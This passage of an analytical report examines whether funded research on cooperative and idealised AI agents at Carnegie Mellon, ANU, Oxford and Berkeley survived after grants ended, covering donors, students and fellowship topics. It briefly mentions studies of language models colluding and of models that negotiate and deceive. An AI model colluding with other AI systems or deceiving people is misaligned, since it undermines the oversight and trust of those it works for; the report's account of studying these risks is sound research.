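The Cooperative AI Foundation gave $500,000 to set up FOCAL and lists the grant's dates as 2021 to 2025. When it announced the grant, the foundation said the Center on Emerging Risk Research would provide another $3 million. The dates of that funding are unconfirmed, and some of it may still be paying for research.

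FOCAL is still open. Carnegie Mellon's *Vincent Conitzer* page lists him as its director, and at least two of its students, Emanuel Tewolde and Ratip Emin Berker, published with him in 2026. Neither counts as new under the test. In April 2024, Tewolde's homepage, *Emanuel Tewolde*, listed Tewolde as a second-year doctoral student, so Tewolde must have started around 2022. Berker had already published with Conitzer by 2024. MATS confirms that Oesterheld has finished and left.

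The best evidence about the lab's funding in 2026 is the acknowledgements in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper published at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Tewolde and Conitzer thank the Cooperative AI Foundation, Macroscopic Ventures, and a fund advised by Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who gives heavily to AI safety, for funding. Tewolde also has a PhD fellowship from the foundation.

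Some of these funders are connected. Macroscopic Ventures has committed $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation, so the foundation's grants and Tewolde's fellowship probably draw on the same money as Macroscopic's direct gift. Macroscopic also seems to be the Center on Emerging Risk Research under a later name. If so, Tallinn is the only new source of money.

Conitzer and Jakob Foerster both advise the foundation, which also funded Foerster's Oxford lab. One of its trustees, Jesse Clifton, is a grantmaker at Macroscopic. Such overlap is normal in a small field, where the experts are also the obvious people to fund, but it makes a second award from the foundation weak evidence that anyone outside this group values the subject.

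There is no sign that the funding is about to stop. According to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* page, the organisation made around $30 million in grants in 2025. It was an early investor in Anthropic, so its future giving may depend partly on how Anthropic's shares perform.

The most promising sign of independence is that people outside FOCAL have taken up related questions. Kiriaki Fragkia, a computer science student at Carnegie Mellon, works on game theory under a different supervisor, Maria-Florina Balcan. Fragkia, Berker and a third author wrote a 2025 conference paper on repeated games in which a player can abandon a partner and start again with someone else. Her case comes close to showing independence, but she was a student before the end of 2025 and now has a fellowship from the Cooperative AI Foundation.

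Perrault and Wilder (2026) argue in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* that Conitzer, Oesterheld and others mostly ask how to design agents that cooperate, and that someone also needs to work out why existing agents do. For example, an agent might help a copy of itself because it cares about the group, or only because the copy shares its goals. An experimenter could tell these apart by giving the two copies opposing goals and seeing whether the help stops. Wilder is at Carnegie Mellon but doesn't list FOCAL as an affiliation, so the paper is evidence that the subject has spread within the university, though not that new doctoral students have taken it up.

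### Is it still the same subject?

FOCAL's recent work looks different from the theorems about programs that read each other. For *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues had six language models play four games in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off. One was the Traveler's Dilemma, the game behind Conitzer and Oesterheld's example of the worthless service. Without added support for cooperation, the recent models always chose selfishly, but they cooperated far more when they could sign contracts or hand their decision to a mediator.

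The same paper still includes theory. It proves that, for ideal players, contracts, mediators, repetition and reputation can each support any outcome that all the players prefer to an equilibrium of the original game. But the theorem draws on known results, and the paper's new contribution is its experiments.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues keep more of the theory of idealised agents. They told nine language models how similar the other player was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six never cooperated at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. The paper then defines an equilibrium for players who expect a similar opponent to change strategy when they do.

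In the example of the two delivery robots, both give way and earn 3 each, and each expects the other to follow any change of policy with probability *b*. If one robot starts to barge a fraction *q* of the time, it expects the other to barge a fraction *bq* of the time. Its average payoff is then 3 + (2 − 3*b*)*q* − *bq*². Barging a little raises this payoff if *b* is below ⅔, so giving way is stable only when *b* is at least ⅔. With *b* = 0, the players are independent and the definition is just the Nash equilibrium.

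I would count this as the same subject. It takes the old question of how an agent should treat its near-copies, gives a new definition, and tests that definition against existing systems. A strict reader might count only the definition and the proofs, and would then conclude that FOCAL's donors now pay for less theory than in 2021.

### ANU: the professor left

The main grant on record at ANU was a public one, Australian Research Council grant DP150104590, which Catt acknowledges. Judging by its number, it belongs to the round that began in 2015. Its amount and exact end date are unconfirmed, but such grants usually last no more than five years, so it had probably ended, or nearly ended, by 2020. Hutter also seems to have won a grant in the Future of Life Institute's 2018 round, but its amount and dates are unconfirmed.

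The news list on Hutter's homepage suggests that recruitment slowed before he left. Under 2018 he lists PhD scholarships and a postdoctoral position as "postponed", and under 2019 he reports that he had moved to DeepMind in London. He doesn't give a reason for the postponement, but he may already have been planning to move, or money may have been short.

By the time Catt finished at ANU, all three supervisors he names (Hutter, Joel Veness and Laurent Orseau) worked at DeepMind. He thanks Veness for supervision that often ran past working hours.

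Sources differ on whether Hutter is still at ANU. His homepage describes him as an honorary professor there, while the computer science publications database dblp lists ANU as a former affiliation on its *Marcus Hutter* page. Both could be right, since an honorary professor can keep the title after leaving the job. A notice on the homepage says parts of the site are out of date, but its news runs to 2025. The difference hardly matters for the test, because his main job has been in London since 2019 either way.

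The best evidence that the subject lasted at ANU is a paper on AIXI agents that Samuel Yang-Zhao published with Kee Siong Ng and Hutter at a leading conference in 2024. If Yang-Zhao wrote it as an ANU student with Ng as the local supervisor, the subject outlasted Hutter's departure for a while. However, Yang-Zhao had already published with Hutter in 2019, so he may have started before the grant ended, and who paid him is unconfirmed. One student would also be weak evidence that the department had kept the subject going.

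The subject has clearly survived elsewhere. Judging by their titles, about 16 of Hutter's refereed papers listed on dblp from 2015 to 2019 were on idealised agents or their safety, as were about 14 from 2020 to 2025. The average fell from about 3.2 a year to 2.3.

Cohen, who moved from ANU to Oxford and then to Berkeley, is an author of 8 of the later 14 papers, and so accounts for most of what survived in Hutter's refereed work. Most of the rest came from DeepMind colleagues and from collaborators who don't appear to have been his students. Catt kept publishing with DeepMind researchers until at least 2024, which suggests he joined the company too.

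Researchers moved to industry more reliably than their research topics did. In 2024, Hutter and Catt, who had come from Canberra, and Shah and Dragan, who had come from Berkeley, co-wrote a Google DeepMind paper on testing language models for dangerous capabilities. The paper was not about AIXI or assistance games.

### Oxford: an institute closed, but the departments stayed

FHI closed in April 2024, and a lack of donors doesn't seem to have been the main reason. In its closing statement, the institute said that Oxford's philosophy faculty had frozen FHI's fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The sceptics overlook that a university can end a subject donors would have kept supporting.

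FHI's closure mattered less for doctorates than one might expect, because FHI was part of the philosophy faculty, while Carey's degree was in statistics and Fox's in computer science. Both finished in the year FHI closed. Students did lose a place to meet, like the one where Carey and Everitt began talking about causal models in 2019.

Fox came through a publicly funded doctoral training centre, which is the strongest reason to think that the subject could continue at Oxford. The same kind of funding could pay for another thesis on causal games, but a student would have to want to write it, and I found no student who started on causal games or incentives at Oxford after 2024.

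The Cooperative AI Foundation's grant of £166,370 to Foerster's lab ran from 2021 to 2023 and paid for a postdoctoral researcher, Christian Schroeder de Witt, so that the new lab could grow faster. The foundation encouraged prospective students to apply to both the engineering department and a doctoral training centre.

In early 2026, Foerster had at least two doctoral students working on related questions. Alistair Letcher studies how to extract an agent's implicit beliefs about the world, a problem close to the one Everitt and Richens worked on. Shashank Reddy Chirra studies how to build agents that can negotiate and debate. Both became fellows of the foundation that year, but the fellowship doesn't normally cover living costs, so each may have another source of income.

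This comes closest to passing at any of the four universities, but it falls short because their start dates and main funding are unconfirmed. The lab also mostly trains agents and observes what they learn, whereas Carey and Fox used causal diagrams to study ideal agents. Oxford still has some of that kind of expertise, since Conitzer holds a second professorship there.

### Berkeley: the same donor renewed

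CHAI has depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, which also funded Carey. It gave the centre about $5.6 million in 2016 and about $11.4 million in 2021, each time for five years. Because the second grant replaced the first, the centre never had to find other money for the subject. The second grant should run out around 2026, and I found no announcement of what will follow it.

Assistance games were still an active subject at Berkeley in 2025. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a paper from that year's ICML by Cassidy Laidlaw, Russell, Dragan and others on solving assistance games at a larger scale. The ICML paper is refereed work from the right department and shows that the subject continued after Hadfield-Menell's thesis, but it appeared while the second grant was running, so it doesn't show that the subject lasted after the funding ended.

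Other grants at Berkeley have funded different subjects. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave Natasha Jaques at the University of Washington and Sergey Levine at Berkeley $450,000 for 2023 to 2025 to study how language models negotiate, deceive and model the people they talk to. The work overlaps with assistance games, but its aim was to build a test for existing models rather than a theory of ideal ones.

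Two of the foundation's 2026 fellows are at Berkeley, but neither is in the department where Hadfield-Menell studied. Annie Ulichney, in statistics, studies how AI can support decisions when data are limited, and also has a fellowship from the US National Science Foundation. Dhara Yu, in cognitive science, studies how people and machines develop social norms. Ulichney's National Science Foundation fellowship shows that public money is available to Berkeley students who want to work on AI and incentives, but not that anyone has used it for assistance games.

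Hadfield-Menell and Fisac hold university posts outside Berkeley, where they could continue the subject, and Hadfield-Menell already has a student working on it. Donors have also supported his other interests, including $134,175 from the Cooperative AI Foundation to run a 2023 contest in which 117 teams trained agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

### What donors want to fund now

If donors still wanted the old theory, some of the students they choose would probably be working on it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports that 14 of 240 applicants succeeded, or about 6%. Applications had risen by 35% from the first year, which implies about 178 in 2025.

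Fellows get annual budgets for expenses such as conferences and computing. A smaller group, called scholars, also gets up to $40,000 a year towards living costs for up to three years. Scholars ranked in the top 1% of applicants, which suggests there were only two or three of them. For everyone else, a university, a supervisor or another funder has to pay the basic costs of the degree. The fellowship can influence which subjects students choose, but it can't fund a department by itself.

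The table sorts the fellows by what they said about their own research.

| Main subject | Fellows | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Formal theory of agents, games or group decisions | Fragkia, Michelle Si, Akash Agrawal | 3 (21%) |
| Language models and other trained agents | Letcher, Chirra, Jennifer Za Nzambi, Matīss Apinis, Tianyi Qiu, Aashiq Muhamed, Joseph Bejjani | 7 (50%) |
| People's use of AI, human reasoning or decision support | Prerna Ravi, Ulichney, Yu, Joshua Ashkinaze | 4 (29%) |

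Between two and five of the 14 work mainly on formal theory, depending on how one counts Agrawal, Letcher and Qiu. Agrawal studies whether safety properties still hold when one combines several agents, which could involve proofs or experiments. Letcher and Qiu both do some theory. None of the 14 mentions AIXI, assistance games or programs that read each other.

Apinis's work is a good example of what has replaced them. He tests how language models reason about Newcomb's problem and about cases where an agent doesn't know which copy of itself it is. Muhamed, at Carnegie Mellon, looks inside models for signs that they are colluding, a danger that Conitzer and Oesterheld described in theory.

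The foundation's larger grants show the same trend. Its December 2024 list has 12 grants in chronological order, and only the last three descriptions mention language models. Some of the earlier grants funded theory close to the theses, such as $123,682 for Joseph Halpern at Cornell to define what it means for an agent, or a group of agents, to intend something.

Donors haven't abandoned formal work, and some fellows will probably prove theorems about language models. But a student who wanted to write a thesis like Leike's today would find it harder to point to a recent award for similar work. This may be reasonable, now that a student can test a capable general system in an afternoon.

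Fellowships have also helped the older theory spread. Sauerberg's homepage, *Nathaniel Sauerberg*, describes a visit to FOCAL under Conitzer and a doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin, supported by the Cooperative AI Foundation. Sauerberg and Oesterheld have since published refereed work on safe Pareto improvements, as have Clifton (the Macroscopic grantmaker) and two colleagues. The subject has therefore survived outside Carnegie Mellon, though largely with money from the donors who funded it there.

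### The results

| University | Grant or funder | Did the subject outlive it in the same department? | Did it survive elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | Cooperative AI Foundation, $500,000, 2021–2025; Center on Emerging Risk Research, $3 million, dates unconfirmed | Too early to say; related donors still pay | Yes, including at Texas |
| ANU | Australian Research Council, from 2015, amount and end date unconfirmed | No clear case; Hutter left in 2019 | Yes, mostly through DeepMind and Cohen |
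| Oxford | Cooperative AI Foundation, £166,370, 2021–2023 | Possibly, for agents that learn; funding and start dates unconfirmed | Yes, but the field was already widespread |
| Oxford | FHI's donors, until the 2024 closure | Unconfirmed for causal models | Yes, at Google DeepMind |
| Berkeley | Open Philanthropy, about $5.6 million from 2016 and $11.4 million from 2021 | Not tested, because the donor renewed | Yes, at MIT |

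It is easier to show that a subject survived elsewhere than at its original university. The last column needs only one paper with a new university's name on it. The third column needs a student's start date, source of income and publications, and students rarely publish the first two. Some subjects with blanks may therefore have passed without anyone recording it.

The result for Carnegie Mellon will not be known for several years. A student who started there in autumn 2026 has had only a few months, and could easily need until 2028 to publish a refereed paper. The paper would count only if someone other than FOCAL's present donors had funded the work.

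A department that lost its donors and kept its professor would be a better test of the sceptics' view, but none of the four is a clear example. Hutter left ANU at about the time the known grant ended, so either event could explain the lack of new students. I suspect his departure mattered more. ANU had its own scholarships, as Leike's case shows, but the one person who could supervise a thesis on AIXI had moved to London.
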